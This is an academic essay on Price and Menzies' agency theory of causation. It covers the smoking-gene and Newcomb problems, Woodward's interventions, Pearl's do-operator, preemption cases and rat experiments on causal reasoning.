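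The defence, as *Egan and Agents* reconstructs it, depends on why Coco would abstain. People usually abstain from chocolate because they don't fancy it, and not fancying it is a sign that they aren't in the pre-migrainous state. Coco does fancy it. He would abstain to avoid a sign of the state, and this motive would explain his abstaining whether or not he was in the state. A rational person takes all her relevant evidence into account, including what she knows about her motives. So Coco should ask how common the state is among people who abstain for his reason, and the doctors' figures don't cover such people. He is left with no reason to abstain, and he has a reason to eat the chocolate because he would enjoy it.

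The same reasoning distinguishes the gene from the tar. If the woman gives up smoking to avoid being a carrier of the gene, she joins the non-smokers for a reason unrelated to her genes, so the figure of 6% no longer applies to her. If she gives up to keep tar out of her lungs, her motive doesn't affect how much tar reaches them. She can discover this difference by noticing which correlations persist when people act on them, without first classifying anything as a cause or an effect.

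It also explains why the woman in Berlin is entitled to ignore the 0.67. That figure describes people who choose a doughnut because they like it. If she chooses by taste too, it may be quite a good estimate of her own chances of having grown up there. But choosing jam in order to have grown up in Berlin would, as Price puts it, "undermine the usual correlation", so the figure gives her no reason to choose jam.

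*Egan and Agents* objects that Price has shown less than he thinks. The pleasure that Coco expects from chocolate is probably due to the pre-migrainous state, so he knows that if he eats it, he is probably in that state. He doesn't know how probable the state is for people who abstain in order to avoid the bad news. This may be enough to stop him from comparing his options by their bearing on migraine, which is all that Price needs for the decision, but it isn't enough for a theory of causation. By the definition, chocolate fails to be a cause only if migraine is no more probable given eating than given abstaining, and not knowing one of these probabilities is no evidence that they are equal.

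Price denied that Coco could believe, while deciding, that eating chocolate goes with the state whatever his reasons for eating it. He argued that a person with a real decision to make must assume that "it is up to him whether he eats" and that his choice will depend on his beliefs and desires. But a craving is a desire, so if the state works by making Coco want chocolate, his choice can depend on his beliefs and desires in the ordinary way and still be a sign of the state.

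The 1993 definition deals with this by stipulating that the agent supposes her act has no prior causes, not even cravings. The pre-migrainous state and the gene then each have the same probability whichever option she considers, which is the exact equality the theory needs. But the argument about Coco's motives was meant to show that the correlation really would fail for someone who tried to exploit it, whereas an agent who follows the definition just leaves the correlation out. Price had already accepted something like this in 1992, when he wrote that the direction of causation is "put in by hand". The argument about motives is still useful because it explains why leaving such correlations out is so often sensible.

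A realist may feel that the agency theory leaves something out. Researchers often discover what causes a disease by applying statistical techniques to records of what people did anyway, without anyone deliberately adopting the cause as a strategy. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, argues that probabilistic theories of causation cannot satisfactorily explain why such techniques succeed. The agency theory explains why the researchers' conclusions are useful, since a person who knows the causes of cancer knows what to avoid. This does not by itself explain why techniques that involve no deliberation reach those conclusions.

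### Can she know what she will do?

The woman in the town can still have a credence about whether she will smoke. The sum that gave 0.18 uses the frequency of the gene and the cancer rates, but not that credence. She might be 32% sure that she will smoke, as she would be about a townsperson picked at random, or 90% sure because she knows herself. Her agent probability for cancer is 0.18 in either case. Similarly, Hieronymi's woman who is certain that she will adopt a child can still ask what would follow if she didn't.

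The crowding-out thesis wouldn't be enough to separate causes from correlations either. Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.2 that she carries the gene, which would rise to 0.5 if she learned that she smokes and fall to 0.06 if she learned that she doesn't. Her credence that she will smoke must then be about 0.32, by the same arithmetic that earlier linked Hájek's credences about his holiday and his wife's worrying. If she can't have a credence about smoking, she must give up at least one of the three figures. She could drop the 0.5 and the 0.06 and treat the gene as unrelated to her choice, which is what the agency theorist wants. But she could also drop the 0.2 and have no opinion about her genes until she has decided, just as Marple suspends her opinion on whether the butler will strike again. She would then compare cancer rates of 0.30 and 0.12 and conclude that smoking causes cancer.

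So the theory needs a weaker claim, that a deliberator treats her act as having no relevant causes when she compares her options. A cause is relevant if it is also connected with the outcome she cares about by a route that doesn't run through the act. She can believe that her act has causes, and even be quite sure that her genes and upbringing influence her, as long as she leaves them out of the comparison. This claim is enough to separate causes from correlations, which seemed to require the crowding-out thesis, and Hájek's objections to that thesis do not affect it.

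### Is the definition circular?

Menzies and Price used their comparison of causation with colour to answer the charge that "bringing about" is already a causal idea. To make the comparison, they had to broaden the idea of a secondary quality. Philosophers usually use the term for a quality that tends to produce a characteristic sensation, and causation produces no such sensation. Menzies and Price thought this usage reflected an old preoccupation with observing the world at the expense of acting in it. They counted a quality as secondary if its concept depends on any typical human response or capacity, including the capacity to act.

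The comparison with colour also helps answer the objection that the agency theory confuses what causation is with how people find out about it. On this objection, experiments are an excellent source of evidence about causes, but that is no reason to mention experimenters when explaining what a cause is. Menzies and Price replied that people who explain red by how things look do not make this mistake. On their account, looking at a tomato is a good way to find out whether it is red, because being red is a matter of how things look.

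Price divides the circularity objection into two claims. The first is that, if the agency theory is right, a person must understand agency before she can understand causation. The second is that she can't, because agency is already a causal idea. The 1993 reply is that the first claim is true but the second is false, because people learn from samples what it is to bring something about. A baby whose leg is tied by a string to a mobile, for instance, can learn that kicking makes the mobile move.

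James Woodward, who has his own theory of causation based on manipulation, found this too close to Hume. Hume traced the idea of a cause to the experience of seeing one thing regularly follow another, and Menzies and Price seemed to have replaced this with the experience of acting. Woodward pointed out that much of what people learn about causes consists of skills and habits that don't derive from conscious experiences. Price replies that they meant "experience" as job advertisements use it, where teaching experience means having taught, not having watched someone else teach.

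This takes care of "bringing about", but the definition of an agent probability contains a second causal idea, because the agent must suppose that her act has no prior causes. The baby has plenty of samples of kicking but none of uncaused kicking. Menzies and Price could answer that the baby doesn't need to think that its kick has no causes. It only has to attend to what follows the kick and ignore what led up to it, which it can do without having the idea of a cause. This is a good answer, but it describes a habit people have when they act and doesn't put the definition into non-causal terms.

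In his later reply, Price accepts this and gives up the definition. He imagines early humans who learn from one another to grunt "red" when they see red things. A theorist explaining how they came to use the word will mention that ripe tomatoes look red to them, but the speakers themselves don't need the idea of looking red. Similarly, people may have come to use causal words because they were pushing, pulling and planting things and needed to keep track of what worked. They had to be agents, but in Price's words "they don't need to think of themselves as agents". He therefore now denies that anyone must understand agency before understanding causation.

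The later reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on finding a way to state the supposition about free acts without mentioning causes. Some statisticians answer the circularity objection more simply. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) presents a theory in which a cause is something that a person could in principle manipulate from outside, and leaves this notion undefined on the ground that it is easy enough to grasp, even though philosophers dispute it. In this theory, the cause is an action that the agent is free to choose, and the effect is an outcome that she doesn't directly control. A loss function measures her dissatisfaction with each combination of action and outcome. She can use it to compare actions without an analysis of "manipulate", so circularity is a problem only for someone who wants to reduce causation to something else.

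### The bottle and the backup

In 2019 the philosopher Shyane Siriwardena argued that Price's change of project doesn't protect the agency theory from the counterexamples that philosophers have long used against definitions of causation. If Price is only describing how people use causal words, perhaps he doesn't need a definition that fits every case. But Siriwardena argued that the theory would then misdescribe how people talk about those same cases.

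Price had never stated an exact rule for the use of "cause", so Siriwardena formulated one. A speaker will agree that A causes B if and only if, when she thinks of A as something she herself brings about, her credence in B is higher given A than given not-A. She may follow the rule without being able to state it, as people follow rules of grammar. The rule fits the "modest subjectivism" about causation that Price set out to motivate in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011). On that view, to learn that smoking is causally relevant to cancer is to learn that someone considering whether to smoke should treat smoking as evidence of cancer.

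The rule works well for general claims but less well for particular events. Suppose an onlooker has just watched Suzy break a bottle with a stone. The onlooker will say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but the throw is over, so the onlooker can't think of it as something she herself might now bring about. The obvious fix is to appeal to events of the same kind. The onlooker thinks that throwing stones at bottles is an effective way to break them, and that this throw and this breakage both happened.

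But suppose Billy threw a stone at the same bottle at the same moment. Suzy threw harder, so her stone arrived first, and Billy's flew through the broken glass. Everyone would say Suzy's throw, not Billy's, broke the bottle. But under the repaired rule, Billy's throw was also a cause, because he too threw a stone at the bottle and the bottle broke.

Considering the throws in advance doesn't help. Siriwardena replaces the children with two robots, programmed to throw at the same time, so that nobody has to guess at their intentions. If neither robot ever misses, the bottle is certain to break even if only one of them throws. Neither throw then changes the probability of a breakage, so by the rule neither is a cause. If instead each robot independently misses one throw in twenty, the probability of a breakage is 0.95 if one of them throws and 0.9975 if both do. Each robot's throw then raises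 the probability by the same amount, 0.0475.

A defender could describe the event more narrowly, as a throw after which the stone hits a bottle. Suzy's throw fits this description and Billy's doesn't. But if somebody picks up Billy's stone half an hour later and breaks another bottle with it, Billy's throw fits too, though he didn't break that bottle either. To exclude this case, the defender would have to require that the throw cause the stone to hit the bottle, but the rule was supposed to explain what "cause" means.

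A more promising approach is to trace what each stone did. Throwing a stone is an effective means of getting it to touch a bottle, and getting it to touch a bottle is an effective means of breaking the bottle. Suzy's stone touched the bottle and Billy's never did, so only Suzy's throw is connected to the breakage by a chain of effective means. Siriwardena worries that people often make causal judgements without knowing of any intermediate steps, and that a chain of causes doesn't always make its first link a cause of its last. When a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the boulder makes her duck and ducking saves her life, but few people would say that the boulder caused her to survive.

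Siriwardena grants that Woodward's theory handles such cases, and an agency theorist can borrow its method. The theorist holds fixed the fact that Billy's stone never touched the bottle while it was whole, then imagines an agent who can throw Suzy's stone or keep it in her hand. If she throws it, the bottle will very probably break, and if she doesn't, it will stay in one piece. For Billy, the theorist holds fixed the fact that Suzy's stone struck the bottle, and then it makes no difference whether he throws. This gives the verdict everyone accepts, that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break and Billy's didn't.

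The theorist has to be careful about which facts she holds fixed. If she held fixed that Suzy's stone struck the bottle while asking about Suzy's own throw, that throw would seem to make no difference either. She must leave free whatever lies on the route from the throw to the breakage, and she needs some causal knowledge to identify that route. But this knowledge is general, such as that thrown stones hit bottles and that the impact breaks them, and the agency theory already explains such knowledge in terms of effective means. She can therefore explain causal claims about particular events without circularity, using general causal claims and a record of what happened. However, she has to give up the simple rule, and she concedes Siriwardena's conclusion that effective strategies alone don't explain how people talk about particular causes.

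In a more difficult case, a golfer's ball is rolling towards the hole when a squirrel kicks it off course, and by a fluke the slope of the green brings it round and in. The kick caused the hole-in-one, although getting a squirrel to kick the ball is a good way to prevent one. Price could say that someone who knew the slope and the exact force and angle of the kick would have regarded that kick as an excellent means to a hole-in-one. Siriwardena answers that Price needs a way to decide how detailed the description should be that doesn't depend on already knowing what caused what. Perhaps the speaker should use everything she knows about the kick and the green when she makes the judgement, except where the ball ended up. This would work if those details made the ball's path predictable, but if the path was still a matter of chance, the kick may have made a hole-in-one less likely even given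 all the details.

Rival theories have the same problem. Glynn (2011), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, notes well-known examples of causes that don't make their effects more probable and of events that make others more probable without causing them. He adds that sophisticated analyses deal with many of these, but only by ruling out some kinds of causation that seem possible. Siriwardena agrees that the cases are a problem for everyone. But Price can't avoid them by turning from causation to causal talk, because people do say that the squirrel's kick caused the hole-in-one.

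## Is a free act the same as an intervention?

The Suzy and Billy case is a problem for the agency theory's treatment of particular events, but Woodward found that the theory can also go wrong about general claims, where it had seemed safest. Suppose a doctor gives some of his patients a drug that does nothing for their illness. Patients who take a pill expect to get better, and this expectation helps them recover (the placebo effect). Whatever the pill contains, 60% of them recover, compared with 40% of patients who get no pill. The doctor chooses whom to treat on a whim, and nothing earlier influences his choice. From his perspective, recovery is still more probable given the drug than without it, so by the 1993 definition the drug causes recovery.

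The definition gives the right answer about handing over a pill, which is an effective way to help these patients. But it also counts the drug inside the pill as a cause of their improvement, even though the drug does nothing.

### Woodward's conditions

Woodward builds his own theory on interventions, which are idealised versions of what an experimenter does. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he says that a change I is an intervention on X with respect to Y when it meets four conditions:

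- I causes X.
- I works as a switch, so that X now depends on I alone and no longer on its usual causes.
- Any causal route from I to Y goes through X.
- I is statistically independent of anything that causes Y by a route that doesn't go through X.

X is a cause of Y if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y or its probability.

The diarist who jams her barometer's needle meets all four conditions. She moves the needle, the air pressure no longer affects it, jamming it doesn't otherwise affect the weather, and she didn't pick the day with the weather in mind. The chance of rain stays as it was, so the needle doesn't cause rain. But none of the conditions requires a person, so if a loose screw fell into the barometer and jammed the needle, that would be an intervention too. As Strandin says, voluntary acts and interventions overlap, but neither class contains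 the other.

The doctor's whim is a voluntary act, but it isn't an intervention on the drug with respect to recovery, because it also affects recovery through the patients' expectations. If he gave everybody a pill, and neither he nor they knew which pills contained the drug, 60% would recover with the drug and 60% without it.

### A doctor who misreads himself

In another of Woodward's cases, the state of the patients' health unconsciously sways a doctor who is running a badly designed trial. Nobody forces his hand, and he would say that he chose freely. Suppose that he has 200 patients, half of them robust and half frail, and that the drug is again useless but there is no placebo effect. Without noticing it, he favours the robust:

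| | Patients | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, treated | 75 | 60 |
| Robust, untreated | 25 | 20 |
| Frail, treated | 25 | 10 |
| Frail, untreated | 75 | 30 |

Of the 100 patients the doctor treats, 70 recover, compared with 50 of those he doesn't treat. His decisions are voluntary, and they affect recovery only through the treatment. But they aren't independent of the patients' health, which is another cause of recovery.

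Pearl's do-operator gives a rule for removing this kind of bias. A causal model has a diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects, and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. The product of these probabilities is the probability of any combination of values. In the doctor's trial it is:

P(health, drug, recovery) = P(health) × P(drug | health) × P(recovery | health, drug)

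For a robust patient who gets the drug and recovers, this comes to 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.3, which matches the 60 patients out of 200 in the table. Pearl writes do(drug) for setting the drug from outside. To find the probabilities that would result, one deletes the factor for the variable that is set and keeps the rest:

P(health, recovery | do(drug)) = P(health) × P(recovery | health, drug)

With any number of variables v₁ to vₙ, the rule is:

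P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(vᵢ)) = the product of P(vⱼ | direct causes of vⱼ) over every j except i

This holds for combinations in which vᵢ has the value somebody set, and every other combination gets probability 0. Summed over robust and frail patients, the probability of recovery is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, whether one sets the drug to "given" or "withheld".

The rule assumes that one can replace a single factor and leave the others unchanged. It also gives the right answer about the placebo if the diagram has separate variables for the pill and the drug. What patients expect changes when the pill is set, but not when only the drug is.

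### What supposing a free act leaves out

An agent probability resolves the biased doctor's case, at least in theory. The same step that gave the woman in the town her 0.18 gives the doctor 0.6 for both options.

But to do the sum, he must know how often robust and frail patients recover, or have some other way to correct for the bias. If he goes by his own results and believes he has been choosing freely, he will put the chance of recovery at 0.7 with the drug and 0.5 without it. Supposing that an act has no causes doesn't change the past acts that produced the data. Price's argument about motives doesn't help him either, because he doesn't know what his motives are.

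Whether someone may treat her acts as interventions therefore depends partly on facts she may have wrong. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, ask what could justify treating them that way. They start with a model that only maps each action to probabilities of outcomes, then look for further assumptions, mainly about symmetry, that would provide the justification. A doctor might assume, for example, that his next patient is interchangeable with those he has already treated. If the biased doctor started choosing whom to treat by coin toss, he would be wrong to assume this about the next patient he treated, because three quarters of those he has treated so far were robust.

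The placebo is a harder case for the agency theory. The patients' expectations follow from the doctor's act, so supposing that the act is free doesn't remove them. Supposing this also doesn't ensure that the act works as a switch. A doctor who puts a patient on a diet may lower her blood pressure, but her blood pressure will still depend on her age and genes.

Even the independence that an agent probability seems to guarantee can fail. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern considers agents with "exotic evidence", meaning evidence about something they regard as an effect of what they are about to do. Suppose that a different drug cures every frail patient who takes it, and that robust patients recover anyway. A reliable clairvoyant tells the doctor that his next patient will recover. If he withholds the drug, he can infer that she is robust, but if he gives it, he can infer nothing about her.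 His choice has no influence on whether she is robust, and he may suppose that nothing influenced his choice, but his credence that she is robust still depends on what he does. By the 1993 definition, withholding the drug would be a cause of her being robust. Such evidence is rare, and an agency theorist could tell the doctor to ignore it, but the supposition about free acts doesn't require him to.

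An obvious repair is to require that the agent bring about A by a method that affects B only through A. This deals with the placebo, but the condition is itself causal. One could try to avoid it by requiring that B be more probable however the agent brings about A. If the doctor slips the useless drug into a patient's soup, the patient is no more likely to recover, so the drug would fail the test. But a drug that works would fail it too, since somebody could deliver it in a soup that makes people worse. We want to count only the methods without side effects on B, and it is hard to say which those are without using causal terms.

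Strandin thinks this is the most serious objection to the older manipulation theories, more serious than the complaint that they are too human-centred or that "bringing about" is already a causal phrase. He argues that these theories, as their proponents usually state them, don't give a sufficient condition for causation, and that making the condition sufficient makes it viciously circular. He argues that Woodward's theory is also circular and so can't define causation. He would keep one part of it, a sufficient condition for causation that he thinks is true, to explain why manipulating things is such a good way to learn about causes.

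### Ties under electric light

Price accepts almost everything Woodward says about the placebo but denies that it undermines the comparison between causation and colour. He borrows a story from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars about John, who works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lighting. Under the lamps, a blue tie looks green to him, and he says it is green. After seeing it in daylight, he learns to allow for the lamps. His first judgement was a reasonable starting point, since people are usually right about colours, but it was open to correction, and Sellars thought it could not have been a judgement otherwise.

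Price thinks acting gives people the same sort of starting point. A doctor who sees patients recover after he gives them a drug presumes the drug caused the recovery. When he hears about placebo effects, he withdraws the presumption or runs a better trial, much as John takes the tie to the door.

Woodward himself had proposed that people learn about causes in roughly this way. By default, they treat their voluntary acts as if they were interventions and the changes that follow shortly afterwards as effects, without having a technical definition of an intervention in mind. "Voluntary" is meant in the ordinary sense in which pouring milk into coffee is voluntary and spilling it is not. The habit is reliable if people can usually tell when they have acted voluntarily, and if their voluntary acts are interventions often enough. Somebody in an unfamiliar house who flips a wall switch a few times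 and watches the ceiling light will normally be right about whether the switch controls it. The same habit would explain why a man who slams a door just as the power fails may briefly feel that he put the lights out.

The comparison with colour is weaker in one respect. We can describe the conditions in which John should trust his eyes, such as daylight and healthy eyes, without mentioning colours. But the conditions in which a doctor should trust his trial are themselves causal, since his choices must affect recovery only through the treatment, if at all, and must have no connection with its other causes. This doesn't bother Price, who no longer tries to define causation, but it gives Woodward some reason to think that the notion of an intervention comes first.

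### Which notion explains the other?

Woodward holds that there is "nothing logically special about human action or agency". Whether a doctor's choice counts as an intervention depends on what it causes and what it is independent of, and the same is true of a falling screw. On his view, interventions explain why acting is such a good guide to causes. Price reverses this order of explanation, because he thinks that people begin with the practical skill of getting things done and that the idea of an intervention develops from this skill as they learn to correct its mistakes.

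An analogy with temperature seems to favour Woodward. People judged heat by touch long before they had thermometers, and they wouldn't have wanted thermometers otherwise. But we now use temperature to explain what we feel, including why lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has just been in snow. Similarly, the idea of an intervention could have come from acting and still explain when acting is a reliable guide. Price would reply that every creature able to measure temperature would find the same thing, whereas interventions are "not sufficiently a unique natural kind". His case against Woodward is therefore no stronger than his claim that agents in a different situation would pick out different changes as interventions.

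Price also takes from Woodward a distinction between three kinds of agent. An ape with a purely egocentric viewpoint grasps only that fruit falls when it shakes a branch itself. An ape with what Woodward calls an agent causal viewpoint also grasps that fruit falls when another ape shakes the branch. An ape with a fully causal viewpoint also grasps that the wind can bring fruit down in the same way, without any agent acting.

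People can think of colour in three similar ways: as a private experience, as an experience that other observers share, or as a property that a tomato has even in the dark. Price admits that a full defence of the 1993 paper would have to study this parallel. The agency theory begins with an agent's own acts, so its defenders need to explain how anyone gets from those acts to causes such as the wind. Price also notes that individuals may not have to take this step themselves. A child might assume from the start that things are as they seem to her, and discover only later that her own point of view accounts for some of how they seem.

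### Do people treat their choices as interventions?

Woodward and Price both expect people to treat their own acts as interventions most of the time. Psychologists can test whether people do this, and the results bear on how people use the idea of a cause and perhaps on how they learn it, but can't settle what causation is. If people do have this habit, Woodward can say that it is useful because acts usually are interventions, and Price can say that the idea of an intervention comes from the habit.

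Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) suggested in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* that people make deliberate decisions by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model. On this view, people don't treat their own choices as evidence of whatever normally causes such choices.

Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, reported four experiments that supported the idea that people think of their choices as interventions. In the first two, participants made choices in scenarios where the statistics and the causal structure could support different choices. For example, a scenario might say that men who do housework are healthier than men who don't, and then explain either that housework is good exercise or that conscientious men both do housework and eat well. The statistics are the same under both explanations, but taking up housework would improve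 a man's health only under the first. Participants chose according to the causal structure rather than the statistics. In the other two experiments, participants treated choices and interventions similarly.

These results fit what both philosophers say about deliberation. They don't show how people come to think this way, because someone must already understand a causal explanation before it can guide her. They may also fit more than one account of how people reason when they choose. Price's Coco, who reasons from evidence but takes his own motives into account, would give the same advice about housework as someone who imagines an intervention.

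People also depart from the pattern. Hagmayer and Sloman discuss self-deception, in which a person's own choice seems to reassure her about something it can't affect. Someone worried about her heart might force herself to run up the stairs and then feel relieved that she is healthy enough to do it. *Causal Models and Intervention in Counterfactual Reasoning, Decision Making, and Judgment* (Sloman, 2014) describes exceptions in how people interpret conditional statements. When people are told to suppose that an effect had been different, they generally draw conclusions about its consequences and not its causes. But they will change their view of the causes if the statement couldn't otherwise be true.

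### Rats, levers and sugar water

Experiments with animals could tell us more about where the habit comes from, since animals can't be told a causal story. If you hear your doorbell, you expect a visitor, unless you pressed it yourself. In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats reason this way about a tone and food.

*Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann 2006) describes a first experiment with 32 rats. Over six days, each rat learned that a light (a click for some of them) was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by sugar water. It also heard a noise that came on with the sugar water. The researchers hoped that the rats would see the light as a common cause of the tone and the sugar water. They then put a lever in each cage. For some rats, pressing the lever produced the tone. Each of these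 rats had a partner in a neighbouring cage that heard the tone at the same moments, whatever the partner did.

Rats that only heard the tone often poked their noses into the feeder, as though they expected sugar. Rats that had produced the tone themselves did this less often. Whether a rat had produced the noise itself made no detectable difference to how often it poked. We would expect this if the rats understood that a tone they had produced wasn't a sign of the light, and so wasn't a sign of sugar. Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that rats can watch events passively and then work out what would follow from their own interventions. They said current theories of learning by association couldn't explain this.

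The evidence was modest. The researchers analysed only 23 of the 32 rats, after excluding five that hadn't learned to poke and losing data from four to equipment failure. The difference between the tone and the noise, on which the causal interpretation depends, only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.05). In a second experiment with 40 rats, the researchers compared this training with training in which the tone came before the light and the light before the food. While the tone was sounding, they found no sign that producing it mattered more after one kind of training than after the other. The predicted difference appeared only 10 to 20 seconds after the tone ended.

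A more mundane explanation is that a rat busy with a lever has less time for the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had considered and rejected this, partly because rats whose lever presses produced the noise still poked their noses into the feeder often. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, repeated both experiments and recorded what the rats did with the lever during the sounds. Rats visited the feeder less in the conditions where they pressed the lever more.

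Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour*, add that the 2009 study failed to reproduce the crucial finding that producing a sound reduced visits to the feeder only after common-cause training. They cite Leising, Wong and colleagues, in *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats*, as contrary evidence. They grant that a conflict between two activities doesn't rule out causal reasoning. A man turning on a sprinkler in front of his house can't be fetching the washing from the back, but he may still know that the sprinkler, and not rain, is wetting the windows. They prefer the explanation that doesn't involve causal reasoning, on the principle that one shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one would do.

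Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, found evidence against both explanations. They gave 20 rats the common-cause training and tracked their movements continuously. Half of the rats could produce the tone with a lever, and these again visited the feeder less while it sounded. However, they spent at least as much time at the far end of the cage as the other rats, which would be surprising if the lever was keeping them busy. In the ten seconds before they touched the lever, they visited the feeder more than their partners in the other half. Bowers and Timberlake think that hungry rats tend to search a place where they have found food and then seize something the size of prey, such as a lever. Even among the rats whose levers did nothing, visits to the feeder rose and then fell before a rat touched the lever, and stayed low for a while afterwards.

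The study was small. Each rat produced only two to nine tones, and there was no comparison with other kinds of training. But it suggests that the drop in visits could come from the way rats feed, whatever they believe about lights and tones. Bowers and Timberlake also point out that the light was off during the test. A rat that believed the light caused both the tone and the food would have known the cause was absent, so it should not have treated the tone as a sign of food, whoever produced it. In the second of the original experiments, the researchers had removed the bulb before testing, and Blaisdell later suggested that rats distinguish between a light that is off and a light they can't check.

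Even a clean result would not have shown whether the rats treated their own acts as special. In another paper from 2018, Bowers and Timberlake observe that the original study treated pressing the lever like any other possible cause of the tone. If a press is enough to produce the tone, a rat that knows this can work out that the tone is no evidence of the light, just as you could explain a ring if you saw a neighbour lean on your doorbell. The rat doesn't need to think of its own act as cut off from prior causes.

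We could still have learned something from the experiment about Woodward's three kinds of agent. A rat with a purely egocentric viewpoint knows only what follows from its own presses, but these rats learned about the light, the tone and the sugar without doing anything. If they had used that knowledge to predict the results of pressing a lever, they would have been relying on connections that hold when no one acts. Bowers and Timberlake don't conclude that rats lack this ability, because the failure of one theory of how rats reason about causes doesn't show that rats can't reason about them.

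## What does the view recommend in Newcomb's problem?

In the examples so far, a person benefits from treating her choice as an intervention. But in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, doing so seems to cost her almost a million dollars.

A woman sees two boxes. The clear one contains $1,000, and the opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast what she would do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows how he works but not what he forecast.

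| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each payoff by its probability given the act:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

A causal decision theorist argues that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the probability q that it is full is the same whatever she does. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she should take both. The philosopher David Lewis, who would have taken both, called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

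It isn't obvious which side an agency theorist should take. Price set out to defend the evidential rule, which favours taking one box, but the agent probabilities that he and Menzies defined seem to favour taking both. Suppose the predictor relies on a personality test. The woman's personality is then a common cause of his forecast and her choice, just as the gene was a common cause of cancer and smoking. If she supposes that nothing earlier caused her choice, then her choice is no evidence about her personality, so q stays the same.

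### The tickle defence

Evidentialists had an answer to the smoking gene problem before Price wrote about it. Skyrms said in 1980 that he had heard it independently from four philosophers, including Lewis and Levi. If a gene makes people smoke, it presumably does so by giving them an urge to smoke, and a woman can tell whether she feels this urge (the "tickle"). Suppose half of the people with the urge carry the gene, whether or not they smoke. A woman who feels the urge then has a 0.30 risk of cancer whether or not she smokes, the same as the average smoker in the town with the gene. Once she knows she has the urge, smoking gives her no further evidence that she carries the gene, so the evidential rule permits her to smoke.

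Price's 1991 argument, the one about Coco and the chocolate, relies on a different kind of self-knowledge. The woman has to know her motive for giving up smoking, but she doesn't have to detect an urge. In 2012 Price listed this argument among the versions of the tickle defence, so the difference is partly one of emphasis, though it matters for people who don't know their own desires.

People who don't know their own beliefs and desires are the main difficulty for the tickle defence, according to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a chapter by Arif Ahmed. Ahmed defends the evidential rule and accepts the tickle defence in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). The commentary objects that the rule requires an agent's choices to fit her beliefs and desires but doesn't require her to know what they are. Lewis similarly complained that decision theory should also advise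 people who lack self-knowledge.

The commentary then describes a gene that makes its carriers want to smoke so much that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. A woman who lacks the gene, but doesn't know it, would slightly enjoy smoking and very much wants to avoid cancer. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would give her the excellent news that she lacks it, and under the evidential rule she should abstain. This looks like a mistake, since she would give up a pleasure without affecting whether she gets cancer.

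Price's argument about motives doesn't help here, because nobody who abstains has the gene, whatever their reason for abstaining. A defender could say that a woman who can weigh the matter calmly must already know that she has no overwhelming desire. But this is the tickle defence again, and it assumes the self-knowledge that the case was meant to rule out.

Newcomb's predictor raises the same problem for the argument about motives. If he can follow a person's reasoning, the people he has predicted correctly include some who took one box because doing so was a sign of a million dollars. The woman's motive doesn't set her apart from them, so she has no reason to think the 99% doesn't apply to her.

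### Fair coins and crystal balls

In his 2012 paper on supernatural evidence, Price accepts that the correlation survives in some versions of the problem, and he recommends taking only one box in those versions. He defends this by comparing causation with chance.

In one of Price's examples, God offers a woman a free bet on a fair coin. She wins $100 if she bets on heads and it lands heads, and $50 if she bets on tails and it lands tails. At even chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. Satan, who has a crystal ball, then tells her truthfully that the coin is fair but that it lands tails on 99% of the occasions when she bets. If she believes him, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50.

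Lewis called information of this kind inadmissible evidence. He thought it overrode the Principal Principle, so a person who had it should follow it rather than the known chances. On this view she should bet on tails. Price then gives her the option of not betting. Satan's figure now describes how the coin lands *if* she bets, and under Lewis's causal decision theory she may not weight the outcomes by probabilities that depend on her act. Price thinks she must therefore use the even chances and bet on heads. It would be odd if the option of refusing a free bet changed which bet she should make, so he concludes that Lewis's views about chance and causation are in tension.

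But this argument works only if she has no credence about whether she will bet. If she has such a credence, b, then her credence in heads is 0.01b + 0.5(1 − b), or 0.5 − 0.49b, and betting on heads is better only if b is below about 0.34. Since she can't lose by betting, she should be nearly certain that she will bet. A causal decision theorist who accepts act credences can therefore avoid the tension by telling her to bet on tails with or without the extra option.

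Price's positive proposal doesn't depend on that example. It extends Ned Hall's idea that no evidence is inadmissible, because chance is by definition an expert on what to believe given one's evidence. For Hall, if Satan's information is good, the chances aren't what they seemed. Price likewise treats causation as an expert on the conditional probabilities a deliberator needs. B depends causally on A if and only if an expert agent, working out how good it would be to bring about A, would take the probability of B given A to differ from the probability of B.

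If the correlation in Newcomb's problem survives from the deliberator's point of view, the agency theory implies that her choice affects whether the opaque box is full, even though the predictor acted yesterday. Price also allows someone to keep the ordinary notion of cause, as Lewis kept the ordinary notion of chance, and accept that rational choice in such cases isn't guided by causal relations. Price thinks the deliberator should take one box under either description.

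To decide whether a correlation survives, he imagines that a random device assigns people to the two options. People assigned to smoke and people assigned to give up smoking would carry the gene equally often, so the correlation between smoking and cancer would disappear. A seer who simply sees the future would forecast even the random choices, so people assigned to one box would still get rich.

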